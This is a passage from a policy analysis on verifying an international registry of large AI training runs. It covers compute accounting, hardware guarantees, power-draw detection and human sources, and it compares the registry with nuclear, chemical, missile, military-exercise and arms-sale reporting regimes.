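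Mauricio Baker of RAND and four co-authors divide the problem further in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from July 2025. They ask whether declared work happened as described, whether it complied with the rules, whether known data centres did any undeclared work, and whether anyone has hidden data centres or scattered stocks of chips. A registry that requires only notice needs answers to all of these questions except the one about compliance, which matters mainly when an entry makes a claim about content, such as Larkfield's statement that its data included no biological sequences. Baker and colleagues observe that a cheat would choose the method least likely to be detected, so excellent evidence about known sites can't make up for ignorance about hidden ones.

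### Accounting for every chip-hour

Inspectors could look for undeclared runs by checking how chips were used. If a compute registry, such as the Global Compute Registry, listed every large cluster, inspectors could ask each owner what its chips were doing. The chip-hours that the owner couldn't explain would set a limit on the size of any undeclared run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by MIRI's Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, describes this as compute accounting.

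Say that Larkfield's supplier has registered 100,000 chips at the site. For the 14 weeks of pre-training, the accounts might look like this:

| Use | Chips | Chip-hours | Training those hours would allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole site | 100,000 | 235 million | 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Larkfield's declared run | 60,000 | 141 million | 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Inference for other customers | 30,000 | 71 million | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP |
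| Repairs and documented idle time | 5,000 | 12 million | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Unexplained | 5,000 | 12 million | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP |

The last column assumes that every chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second, as Larkfield's do. If the other entries are true, inspectors can rule out an undeclared run above the American threshold of 10^26 at this site, but not one above the EU's 10^25. They must account for just over 70% of the site's chip-hours to rule out a run above the American threshold and 97% to rule out one above the EU's, so hardly any of the records can be vague in the EU case.

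The accounts also have to become more precise as clusters grow, because the same 5% gap at a site with a million chips would allow a run of 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP. Inspectors should add up the unexplained hours at all of an owner's sites, since a developer could split a run between them. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a developer could train one model across data centres near 23 gas power plants, joined by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips more than buildings, partly for this reason.

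Much of the paperwork needed to check declarations already exists for rented chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that cloud companies estimate the compute used by each of a customer's jobs with the usual hardware formula, then compare the total with the hours billed. Bills are good evidence because cloud companies want payment for every hour. A developer that trains on its own chips has no such bills, so inspectors would depend more on its internal logs. Tracking a customer that uses several cloud companies would require those companies to share information.

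A complete set of accounts could still be false. If the 30,000 chips listed under inference had been training a model, they could have performed about 10^26 FLOP, and the table would still balance. Inspectors therefore need evidence of what the chips did as well as how long they ran.

They also need to know that the list of chips is right. Under the simpler of two schemes that Scher and Thiergart describe, countries report where their AI chips are, and inspectors visit to look for a random sample. If 1% of the 100,000 registered chips were missing, an inspector who checked 300 serial numbers at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. Cameras and seals could deter anyone from moving chips between visits. New chips are easier to track than old ones, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced kinds, whereas millions of existing chips have never been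 on any central list. Scher and Thiergart think a registry of chip owners and locations could be feasible in under a year, given strong political will.

### Testing a declared run

Much of the work on checking training runs goes back to Shavit (2023), *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, which proposes a scheme with three parts. AI chips occasionally save a copy of the model's parameters in their memory. The developer keeps records detailed enough to show how its training produced those parameters. Authorities monitor the supply of chips so that nobody can build up a large untracked stock. The scheme could expose missing entries as well as false ones, because a saved copy that matched no declared run would be evidence of an undeclared run.

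An inspector can also use the developer's records to repeat randomly chosen stretches of the declared run, from one saved copy of the model to the next, and see whether the results roughly match. Suppose Larkfield's run consists of 1,000 equal stretches and the inspector repeats 10 of them. That would take about 1.4 million chip-hours, or 600 chips working for 14 weeks. If Larkfield had invented 30% of the run, the inspector would have a 97% chance of picking at least one invented stretch. If it had invented 10%, the chance would be 65%.

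Inspectors would need to repeat the declared work on computer clusters that both sides trust, and Baker and colleagues describe how to build such clusters as an unsolved problem. They also warn that a developer might fabricate results that pass a simple repeat, so inspectors would need additional tests. Even a perfect repeat would show only that the declared training took place, and would not reveal other work on the same chips.

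Simpler checks can catch some false figures. If Larkfield had declared 10^26 FLOP for the same chips and dates, its chips would have averaged 20% of peak speed instead of 40%. A badly run project can average 20%, but an inspector would want to know why the company had paid for twice the chips it needed.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and identified six largely independent ways to check compliance, which they call layers. Each layer, if fully built, could in principle work alone, and a government that used several could tolerate a failure in one.

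| Layer | What it could detect | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Work that doesn't match the records the chips have signed | Early versions exist; reliable ones need development and perhaps new chips |
| Network taps, which copy a sample of the data passing between chips | Data traffic that declared work wouldn't produce | Needs development; the strongest version needs redesigned hardware around the chips |
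| Analogue sensors, such as power meters, combined with repeating declared work | More computation than the developer declared, or a different kind | Needs development, though existing data centres could add the sensors |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that employees know about | Could start soon; effectiveness uncertain |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between the entry and what employees say | Could start soon; effectiveness uncertain |
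| National intelligence | Hidden sites, false entries and secret projects | Already in use; other countries can't easily check the findings |

The technical layers cover only chips whose location inspectors know, so hidden sites require another method. One option is to track each chip from the factory until its owner destroys it. Another is to build chips or servers that block prohibited work, or that stop working without regular permission. Requiring such permission would turn a registry into a licensing regime, which governments that had agreed only to exchange notices would probably reject.

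Baker and his co-authors also list 15 weaker methods, including satellite images, financial audits and cameras in data centres. They regard these as supplements because each is too narrow or too easy to defeat. A financial audit might still expose a developer that paid for 100,000 chips and declared 60,000.

### Chips that vouch for their own work

In the most ambitious designs, a chip signs a digital certificate stating which code and data produced a given model. A registry could then check Larkfield's entry against certificates from its chips instead of relying on the company's word. Nvidia and other companies already sell some of this technology, including a feature called Confidential Computing, which lets several parties run an agreed program on their data without revealing it to one another. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic to run confidential safety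 tests.

It is unclear whether such features would withstand a government determined to break them. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions of this and related technology. Companies usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture. Replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, whereas grants for research on one leading alternative totaled about $4 million in 2024.

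A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, puts a small secure processor next to the AI chip, inside a case that reacts to tampering, for example by disabling the chip. Engineers could add it to existing chips, and the secure processor could be slower and simpler than the chip it monitors. Scher and Thiergart estimated that one version would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install.

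*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests installing the devices first in the data centres that train the most powerful models. The devices would confirm each reported run, and others could then check that every publicly available model came from one of those runs. If every model did, a large undeclared run would be less likely. This check would miss models that a developer kept to itself, and the devices can't show what happens in data centres that don't have them. The paper warns that governments could continue an AI race in secret.

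Scher and Thiergart also favour a simpler device that limits how fast data can move. Engineers would group chips into sets of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each set and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry the text of questions and answers, but not the much larger flow of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. If the 30,000 chips that Larkfield's supplier uses for inference were grouped this way, inspectors would have good reason to trust that part of the accounts without seeing any code.

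Progress on chips that count their own operations has been slow. In April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated them as still needing research, and cited an estimate that developing them would take 18 months to 4 years, and spreading them widely enough another 4 years. On that estimate, if serious work began in January 2027, the chips would be common between mid-2032 and early 2035. By contrast, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, finds that governments could verify many agreements without speculative technology, though some would need major investment in equipment. The two judgements are compatible. A registry of very large runs needs less demanding checks than a treaty that limits what developers may do, so it could begin with inspections, bills and chip lists while engineers worked on the rest.

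### Recognising training from its power draw

A power meter can help check the claim that certain chips were only doing inference, which is the weak point in the accounts. It measures from outside the chips, so inspectors don't have to trust the operator's hardware or software. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted in April that no published study had measured how often such a test would wrongly flag an honest operator.

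*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, October 2026) gave a first estimate. Its test relies on the regular rise and fall in power use during large training runs. All the chips calculate at once, which takes a lot of power, then exchange results, which takes less, and the cycle repeats about once a second. Inference has no such steady rhythm, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

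The researchers generated artificial power readings for a data centre in which one main job accounted for 90% of the AI workload's peak power. They made 200 five-minute readings with a training run as the main job and 200 with inference, all with several small training and fine-tuning jobs running in the background. The detector uses a method borrowed from sonar and the search for gravitational waves to follow a rhythm even as it speeds up or slows down. The rhythm can change speed because one slow or overheated chip can delay all the others.

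The researchers set the detector to give false alarms on 1% of the readings without a main training run. It then caught every training run whose rhythm was steady or varied moderately, and 96% of those whose rhythm varied most. A simpler detector that looked for a fixed rhythm caught 98% of steady runs but only 23% of those with moderate variation. The better detector needs only a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second.

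With a 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute period, an honest data centre would set off about three alarms a day, because a day contains 288 such periods. The researchers therefore also combined the results from a whole day. In 2,000 simulated days without a main training run, the combined test raised three false alarms. When operators tried to hide their training, it detected at least 87% of runs within a day.

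All of these rates come from simulations. The researchers based the training pattern on published measurements, but designed the inference pattern themselves and had no readings from a real data centre to compare it with. The detector responds to a regular rhythm, so other computing jobs with such a rhythm could also set it off. An alarm would therefore justify questioning the operator or inspecting the site more closely, but would be weak grounds for an accusation. The test also can't measure the size of a run, so at a site where small training jobs are allowed, inspectors would need other evidence to tell a permitted job from an undeclared large one.

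Power use gives only a rough idea of a training run's size. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), the same researchers calculated how much extra computation could go unnoticed in a record of total power, as a share of the machine's maximum capacity. The margin is wide because the energy per operation varies with the kind of work. In tests on Nvidia's A100 chips, power readings alone could have missed extra work equal to 116% of capacity in the worst case, so they set no limit. The margin fell to 5.9% when inspectors could also repeat the declared work under the same operating conditions and other restrictions applied. For Larkfield's 60,000 chips over 14 weeks, 5.9% would be about 3 × 10^25 FLOP if they behaved like A100s. That is well below 10^26 but three times the EU threshold.

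Sensors close to the chips do better. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports a test using 23.4 hours of recordings from a coil that senses the current flowing to a chip. The detection software was trained only on permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9% of short stretches of prohibited training. When the researchers mixed hidden training with declared inference, it detected all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

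One false alarm is too few to give a reliable rate. If the rate held for each of 100,000 chips, inspectors would receive more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so they would have to look for alarms from many chips at once. The method also depends on an honest recording of permitted work at the start, which inspectors would need to supervise.

### Inspectors, employees and intelligence agencies

The layers that rely on human sources are the only ones governments could use almost immediately. They depend on many people knowing about a large run. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that developers named for three earlier models: 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. These lists leave out many others who might notice something, such as construction workers and suppliers' staff.

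If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a hidden run, the chance that at least one would report it would be 94%. With only the 85 people OpenAI listed as core contributors, it would be 57%. Real chances wouldn't be independent, because a government running a secret project would choose people it trusted and watch them closely. AI systems may also take over enough of the work that fewer people would know about the run.

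A registry would make whistleblowing easier because it would contain specific claims. An engineer who could confidentially read that Larkfield had declared one run since March would know whether there had been another. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends that verifiers meet employees regularly in person, accept anonymous reports and consider financial rewards. Interviews, by contrast, may expose a lie that the employee meant to protect. Inspectors could ask only questions from a narrow, agreed list, to learn about undeclared runs without collecting trade secrets.

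Inspections are best for confirming what a developer has declared, such as the number of chips in a building. They can help find hidden clusters only once there is a lead on a particular site. Intelligence agencies can provide that lead through informants, intercepted messages or hacking, without the other government's consent. Smaller states could rely on the findings of larger ones, but they would have to trust a government that might have its own reasons for making an accusation.

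Anyone can look for the largest sites. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of American data centres from land-use maps, permits for gas turbines, and satellite and aerial pictures of cooling equipment, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Some of these clues are much easier to get in countries that publish their permits.

### How large a hidden run could anyone find?

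*How to Catch a GPU* estimates how hard it would be to hide clusters of different sizes, measured in chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100. The table combines its findings and those of Scher and Thiergart with the time each cluster would need if each chip performed 400 trillion operations per second.

| Hidden cluster | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Prospects of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
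| 1,000 chips | 9.5 months | 8 years | Poor from outside; sales records and informants are the main hope |
| 10,000 chips | 29 days | 9.5 months | Satellites can usually spot an ordinary site, but may miss a concealed one |
| 100,000 chips | 3 days | 29 days | Good, since concealment is difficult, though still possible |
| 1 million chips | 7 hours | 3 days | Roughly the upper limit, given how many chips are untraced |

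The last row comes from production figures. *How to Catch a GPU* traces 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced to the companies that own them, and estimates that investigators could trace much of the rest. That would leave about a million unaccounted for. These chips are unlikely to be in one place, so the largest hidden cluster is probably much smaller.

A hidden run of 10^26 FLOP within a year would need about 8,000 chips, near the lower end of what outsiders can reliably find. A run of 10^25 would need only 800. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) likewise predicts that large clusters would be known and monitored under an agreement, while small secret ones might escape. A registry with a threshold of 10^26 could therefore realistically aim to be complete, at least for large and hurried projects. With a threshold of 10^25, governments would have to rely mainly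 on chip records and informants to find hidden runs.

How soon anyone would find a hidden run depends mostly on whether inspectors already monitor the site. A power meter could give the first sign of a run within minutes and provide strong evidence within a day, if the simulations hold up. Compute accounting would reveal a gap when the owner next submitted its records, possibly after the run had ended. A secret cluster of 100,000 chips could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in a month, so intelligence agencies would probably have to discover the cluster while it was being built.

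Checks don't have to be perfect to discourage cheating. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* cites a principle from cryptography that cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the expected gain. If the penalty were three times the gain, a detection chance above one in three would be enough. Two independent checks that each had a 20% chance of detecting cheating would together have a 36% chance, just above that threshold. Deterrence could fail if a government believes that a secret run could give it a decisive military advantage, because the gain might then seem larger than any likely penalty. It could also fail if the only penalty for a missing entry is a fine that a frontier developer could easily afford.

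## What do other international reporting regimes show?

Governments already file declarations about nuclear material, industrial chemicals, missile launches, military exercises and arms sales. Training runs differ from all of these because most computation serves ordinary commercial purposes, private companies own most of the computing hardware, and the same amount of computation produces a more capable model each year. But officials have run these regimes for decades and encountered most of the problems a registry would face, including missing entries, activities kept just below a threshold, and members that stop filing.

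### Nuclear material

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, a system of accounts and inspections meant to show whether anyone has diverted nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons. Under the standard agreement with the IAEA, a state declares all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, apart from small exempt amounts. Plant operators, some of them private companies, keep the accounts. A national authority collects them and reports any change within 30 days of the end of the month in which it happened. IAEA inspectors count, weigh and sample the material and compare the results with the accounts. The agency keeps the details confidential and publishes general conclusions once a year. A registry of AI training runs could use almost the same reporting chain, from company to government to international body.

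The system's best-known number is the significant quantity. *The IAEA's “Significant Quantity”*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, explains that this is the approximate amount of material from which the IAEA can't rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive, allowing for processing losses. An older edition of the agency's glossary, on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's website, lists 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), or 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium. The significant quantity is not a reporting threshold, since states must declare much smaller amounts. Inspectors use it to decide how thorough to be, because their goal is to notice if that much goes missing. For fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium, they aim to notice within a month.

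Governments could treat training runs the same way. Developers would declare every run above 10^25 FLOP, but inspectors would only have to make sure nobody had hidden one above 10^26. Inspectors could then tolerate much larger gaps in a site's chip-hour accounts.

The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, called the nuclear figures technically indefensible and proposed cutting those for plutonium and highly enriched uranium about eightfold, to roughly 1 kg and 3 kg, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. The IAEA's 2022 glossary still uses the old values. The 20% line also creates a sharp step. A stock of 375 kg of uranium enriched to just under 20% counts as one significant quantity, but at 20% it counts as three, although the material is practically the same. Any compute threshold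 would create a similar step. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics, so a value chosen decades ago is still useful even if it is too generous, but the compute needed for a given capability may fall tenfold in about two years.

Iraq exposed the system's biggest gap, which was that inspectors could check whether a country's declarations were correct but had no good way to check whether they were complete. Iraq had accepted safeguards in the 1970s, and throughout the 1980s inspectors visited its declared reactors and fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors had no right to enter, and Iraq was building large plants elsewhere. Inspectors could still account for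 the highly enriched fuel that Iraq had declared.

Verification worked better at first in North Korea. In 1992 the country declared that it had once separated less than 100 grams of plutonium. Inspectors analysed samples and concluded that it had separated plutonium several times. When the IAEA asked to inspect two more sites in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A consistency check could likewise expose a false entry in an AI registry, but the state that filed it could still leave.

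The IAEA responded to Iraq by asking states for more information, and asking for it earlier. States had previously described a new plant about 180 days before nuclear material arrived. From 1992 the IAEA asked for the design as soon as a state decided to build. Iran accepted the new rule, then announced in 2007 that it was returning to the old one. In September 2009 it disclosed an enrichment plant under construction inside a mountain at Fordow, which Western intelligence agencies had already found, and argued that its notice was early under the old rule. The IAEA held that a state couldn't drop the new rule on its own. The drafters of a registry would similarly need to decide whether a training run must be declared when the company signs for the chips or when the chips start running, and prevent members from choosing for themselves.

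The Additional Protocol, a voluntary second agreement that the IAEA approved in 1997, requires states that accept it to also declare uranium mines, factories that make parts for enrichment machines, research that uses no nuclear material, and their general plans for the next ten years. Inspectors can visit a much wider range of places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to check for traces of uranium or plutonium. More than 140 states have the protocol in force, but Iran, Brazil and Argentina do not.

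For training runs, the equivalent would be declarations of what a large run needs, such as chip purchases, new data centres and power contracts. An undeclared run might then show up as a cluster with no declared purpose. Surface samples have no good equivalent, because uranium particles can remain on a wall for years, while a developer could delete the logs and saved copies of a secret run in an afternoon.

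Copying the membership rules of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would be a mistake for an AI registry. The five nuclear powers the treaty recognises don't have to accept safeguards, though they have volunteered some civilian sites. *Weapon-Grade Plutonium and Uranium, Tracking*, an older encyclopedia entry, estimated that the IAEA safeguarded only about 24 of the world's 3,000 tons of plutonium and highly enriched uranium. The exempt powers include the United States and China, where most of the largest training runs take place, so a registry with the same exemptions would miss most of those runs.

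### Industrial chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997 and has 193 members. Many of the chemicals it covers have ordinary uses in private industry, so regulating them raises a problem much like AI's. The treaty bans chemical weapons and requires states to report on the factories that could help to make them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) receives the declarations and inspects the sites.

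The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. Schedule 1 consists mainly of warfare agents such as sarin. A state may hold no more than a tonne of these in total, for research, medicine or testing protective equipment. For the other classes, the Convention sets an annual amount above which a site must be declared and, usually, a higher amount above which it is open to routine inspection.

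| Class | Example | Declare above | Routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, most sensitive | BZ, an incapacitating drug | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | Amiton, a nerve agent first sold as a pesticide | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, ingredients | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in mustard gas | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
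| Most unlisted organic chemicals | Many ordinary products | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

For scheduled chemicals, the inspection threshold is about seven to ten times the declaration threshold, so a factory may have to declare its activities without being subject to routine inspection. Compute thresholds of 10^25 FLOP for declaration and 10^26 for inspection would have a similar ratio. The chemical industry has therefore worked for almost thirty years under the principle Heim and Koessler argue for, that stricter duties call for higher thresholds.

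The deadlines also suit training runs. For Schedules 2 and 3, states submit forecasts at least 60 days before each calendar year and report what happened no later than 90 days after the year ends. If a company plans additional activity after the forecast, the state must declare it at least five days before it starts. Larkfield signed for its chips on 11 January, too late for the autumn forecast, so its government would have to declare the run by 24 February. This is simpler than the EU's rule for AI models, because nobody has to decide exactly when a company's plan counts as knowledge.

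Companies accept the inspections partly because of the Convention's rules on secrets. The OPCW may ask only for the minimum it needs. States mark their information as confidential, and staff see it only if their work requires it and remain bound by secrecy agreements for five years after they leave. When inspectors analyse samples on site, they can set their equipment to show only matches with chemicals relevant to the Convention, which keeps the rest of a company's recipe secret. Inspectors of AI developers could apply the same principle by using a program that searches Larkfield's logs for signs of an undeclared run and shows only whether it found any.

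Trade rules give countries another reason to join the Chemical Weapons Convention. Members may not sell Schedule 2 chemicals to non-members, and they need assurances about how non-members will use Schedule 3 chemicals. The American chemical industry supported ratification in the 1990s, partly because it didn't want to lose foreign customers. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would rely on the same incentive.

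In July 2023 the OPCW confirmed that states had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. Before the pandemic it carried out around 240 industry inspections a year. The failures mostly involved what states hadn't declared. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 23 sites. An OPCW team then spent years questioning gaps in the declaration, and in April 2017 Syrian forces used sarin again. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than 100 further locations might have been connected to the programme.

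Some dangerous chemicals are also missing from the lists. Chlorine is on none of the schedules because industry uses it everywhere, and attackers in Syria used it repeatedly. Using it as a weapon is illegal, but making it requires no special declaration. The nerve agents known as Novichok weren't on the lists either when Russian agents used one in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018. Members added them in a change that took effect about 27 months later, in June 2020. The Convention has a faster procedure for technical changes, which can take about 14 months if nobody objects. That is quick for a treaty, but at the rates considered earlier, training efficiency could improve threefold to eightfold in those 14 months.

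Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, at short notice and with no right of refusal. No member has ever requested one, even against Syria. A government that did would reveal what it suspected, and might be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing. Governments designing a registry should probably not count on a similar power to find many hidden runs.

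The measurements are harder to transfer to AI training runs. A tonne of phosgene is as dangerous now as it was in 1997, and an inspector can identify it from a sample. Inspectors at a data centre have no equally simple way to tell training from inference.

### Missile launches

A government that detects an unexpected missile launch has only minutes to decide whether it is a test or an attack. Launch notices make it less likely to mistake a test for an attack. They are confidence-building measures, which reduce uncertainty between states without limiting their forces.

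The United States and the Soviet Union signed the main agreement on missile launch notification on 31 May 1988. It requires each side to give at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the expected impact area, and is sent through dedicated communication centres in the two capitals. It remains valid for four days, so a short delay needs no new message. For a submarine, the launch area can be as large as a quarter of an ocean, and each government decides how large an impact area to give. The notice is detailed enough to keep the other side from mistaking a test for an attack without revealing where the submarine is.

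*Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) treats the 1988 agreement as a model of how technical cooperation can survive extreme political tension. When Russia suspended its part in New START, the treaty that limited Russian and US nuclear weapons, in 2023, it said it would keep sending launch notices under the 1988 agreement. In 2000 the two governments also agreed to set up a joint centre for early-warning data and a broader system of notices before and after launches, but disputes over missile defence and a lack of trust prevented both. Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined bilateral agreements last, while broad and intrusive ones often fail because the parties' security interests are too different.

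A notice is useful only if it reaches the right people. In January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from northern Norway. Norway had informed Russia weeks earlier, but the message didn't reach the radar crews, who thought the rocket might be a missile from an American submarine. Russian officers activated the briefcase President Yeltsin would have used to order a nuclear strike, and several minutes passed before it was clear that the rocket wasn't heading for Russia. A registry could fail in the same way if a trade ministry received Larkfield's filing in February but the cyber-defence agency didn't hear about it until August.

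The Hague Code of Conduct, a political commitment rather than a treaty, was set up in 2002 to make launch notices a worldwide practice. More than 140 states have joined, promising to announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets and to describe their programmes once a year. Alberque and colleagues note that China, North Korea and Pakistan have stayed out. Even leading members have not always complied. Russia stopped sending notices under the Code in 2008, and the United States did not commit to sending them until 2010. The Code has no inspectors, but countries with warning satellites can see most large launches.

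Countries outside the Hague Code have sometimes made their own arrangements. In 2005, India and Pakistan agreed to give each other at least three days' notice of ballistic missile tests. The agreement doesn't cover cruise missiles, and in March 2022 India accidentally fired one that landed in Pakistan. India couldn't have given notice of an accident, but the case shows why Alberque and colleagues want the Hague Code to cover cruise missiles too. Similarly, a registry that listed only pre-training would leave out reinforcement learning.

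China's record matters most for a registry, because an agreement on training runs would mean little without China. China and Russia agreed in 2009 to notify each other of certain launches, and in 2020 they extended the agreement for ten years. But China has resisted a similar agreement with the United States, citing operational security and the risk that the notices would help American intelligence. In September 2024 it tested an intercontinental missile over the Pacific and told "relevant countries" beforehand, including the United States. Alberque and colleagues see this as a possible opening and recommend that the American and Chinese governments build on it at their summits.

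Chinese officials could raise the same objections to declaring training runs, and with better reason, because start dates and chip numbers might reveal more about an AI laboratory than a launch notice reveals about a missile. If Beijing follows its missile practice, it would be more likely to occasionally report individual runs than to accept a standing duty to report them. American negotiators could treat such a report as a first step. A notice with a few deliberately vague fields, like those in the 1988 agreement, would also be easier to accept than Belfield's eight items. A first notice might give only the month, the country and a broad range of compute.

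Training runs lack two conditions that make launch notices work. A rocket's exhaust is visible from space, so a government that launches without notice expects the other side to see it. A training run in an existing data centre may give outsiders no sign that it has started. Launch notices also calm the recipient by showing that a frightening event is only a test, whereas news of a very large training run could be alarming even if it was accurate.

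### Military exercises

Large military exercises can hide preparations for an invasion, so European states have given notice of them since the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. The current rules are in the Vienna Document, which covers the members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), including Russia and the United States. States must announce a ground exercise in Europe of 9,000 or more troops at least 42 days ahead. If it involves 13,000 or more, they must invite observers from the other members, according to the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information* (2012).

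These thresholds came down in steps as relations improved. Helsinki asked for voluntary notice, 21 days ahead, of manoeuvres with more than 25,000 troops. The Stockholm agreement of 1986 required 42 days' notice from 13,000 troops, and the Vienna Document lowered the figure to 9,000 in 1992. This suggests that states could start a registry with a high threshold and lower it once filing has become routine. The most important breakthrough at Stockholm was that the Soviet Union agreed to inspections on its own territory, after years of resisting them.

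Progress then stopped. OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011* describes that year's update as the end of an 11-year deadlock, but the update did not change the main thresholds. Members had called for lower ones because modern armies can do a great deal with fewer troops. Any change needs every member's consent, so Russia could block later proposals. According to the encyclopedia article *Vienna Document*, Russia objected in late 2020 that a broader arms control agreement had to come first. Troop numbers are a much steadier measure of military strength than compute is of AI capability, yet the thresholds based on them still went out of date before members could agree to change them.

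In July 2011, an official who coordinated work on the Vienna Document called it a "success story" with a high level of implementation, writing in the OSCE yearbook from IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg. The next decade was much worse. In February 2014, as Russia prepared to seize Crimea, it ordered a sudden readiness check involving about 150,000 troops. The Vienna Document exempts exercises from its 42 days' notice if the troops themselves get no warning, so a government can legally give notice at the last minute. A registry should not give developers a similar exemption for runs they describe as unplanned. The Chemical Weapons Convention's five-day rule deals with late plans better.

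The best-known dispute concerns Zapad 2017, a joint exercise by Russia and Belarus. The two governments declared about 12,700 troops, just below the 13,000 at which the Vienna Document requires observers. Western estimates ranged from just over 40,000 to 100,000 and included other Russian exercises held at about the same time. Russia counted those separately, and had some basis for doing so, because the Vienna Document applies to activities conducted under a single operational command. A government can therefore stay below the threshold by dividing a large exercise among several commands, even if it reports the size of each part accurately.

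A developer could do the same with a training run, which is why the European Commission's rule that all work on a model counts towards one total is valuable. A developer that declared 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP when the threshold was 10^26 would be harder to deal with, because the 2% difference would be too small for anyone to show that the figure was false.

As a partial remedy, the Vienna Document also requires states to announce any exercise with at least 250 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 large artillery pieces, however few soldiers take part. A registry could similarly require a declaration for any run above 10^26 FLOP or 50 million chip-hours. With chips like Larkfield's, a run could reach 10^26 FLOP in fewer chip-hours only if they averaged more than 55% of peak speed. A developer that understated its utilisation, the hardest number to check, would still have to declare the run if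 its rental bills showed more than 50 million chip-hours. Faster chips would make the chip-hour threshold outdated, however, so the registry would have to revise both figures.

Members can also check on each other. Each must accept up to three inspections a year, answering a request within 24 hours and giving access within 36. Other members often use up a country's three inspections in the first few months. Any member can also ask another to explain an exercise or troop movement that looks unusual, and the reply is due within 48 hours. Ukraine asked Russia for an explanation on 11 February 2022, when Russia had well over 100,000 troops near its borders. Russia gave no satisfactory answer and invaded on 24 February.

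The rules still did some good, because Russia's refusal to explain itself gave other governments a clear breach to point to and supported what intelligence agencies were already telling them. A right to ask questions within a fixed period would be worth including in a registry for the same reason. But neither the Vienna Document nor a registry could stop a government that had decided to accept the consequences.

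### Arms sales

Of these regimes, the UN Register of Conventional Arms is the closest in form to a simple international registry. The General Assembly created it in 1991, after Iraq had built up a huge arsenal and invaded Kuwait. By 31 May each year, the UN asks governments to report the previous year's imports and exports of small arms and of weapons in seven other categories, including tanks, combat aircraft, warships and missiles. Reporting is voluntary, nobody checks the entries, and anyone can read them online. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, says 175 countries have reported at least once.

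Few countries report every year. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2015) counted 85 to 99 reports a year in the 1990s and a peak of 126 in 2001, and found that the number fell rapidly after 2006. Reporting was lowest for 2016. According to SIPRI, only 34 countries, and none of Africa's 53, had submitted a report for that year by the end of 2017. *The end of transparency in international arms transfers?* (2022), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, counted 40 reports on 2021 by August 2022. Such early counts are too low because many reports arrive late.

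Participation has since partly recovered. By October 2025, the American think tank Stimson Center (2025) had found 77 reports covering 2022 and 68 covering 2024. UNODA's *Note verbale UNROCA Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026) says that 75 countries, about 39% of UN members, submitted reports in 2025, up from 71 the year before.

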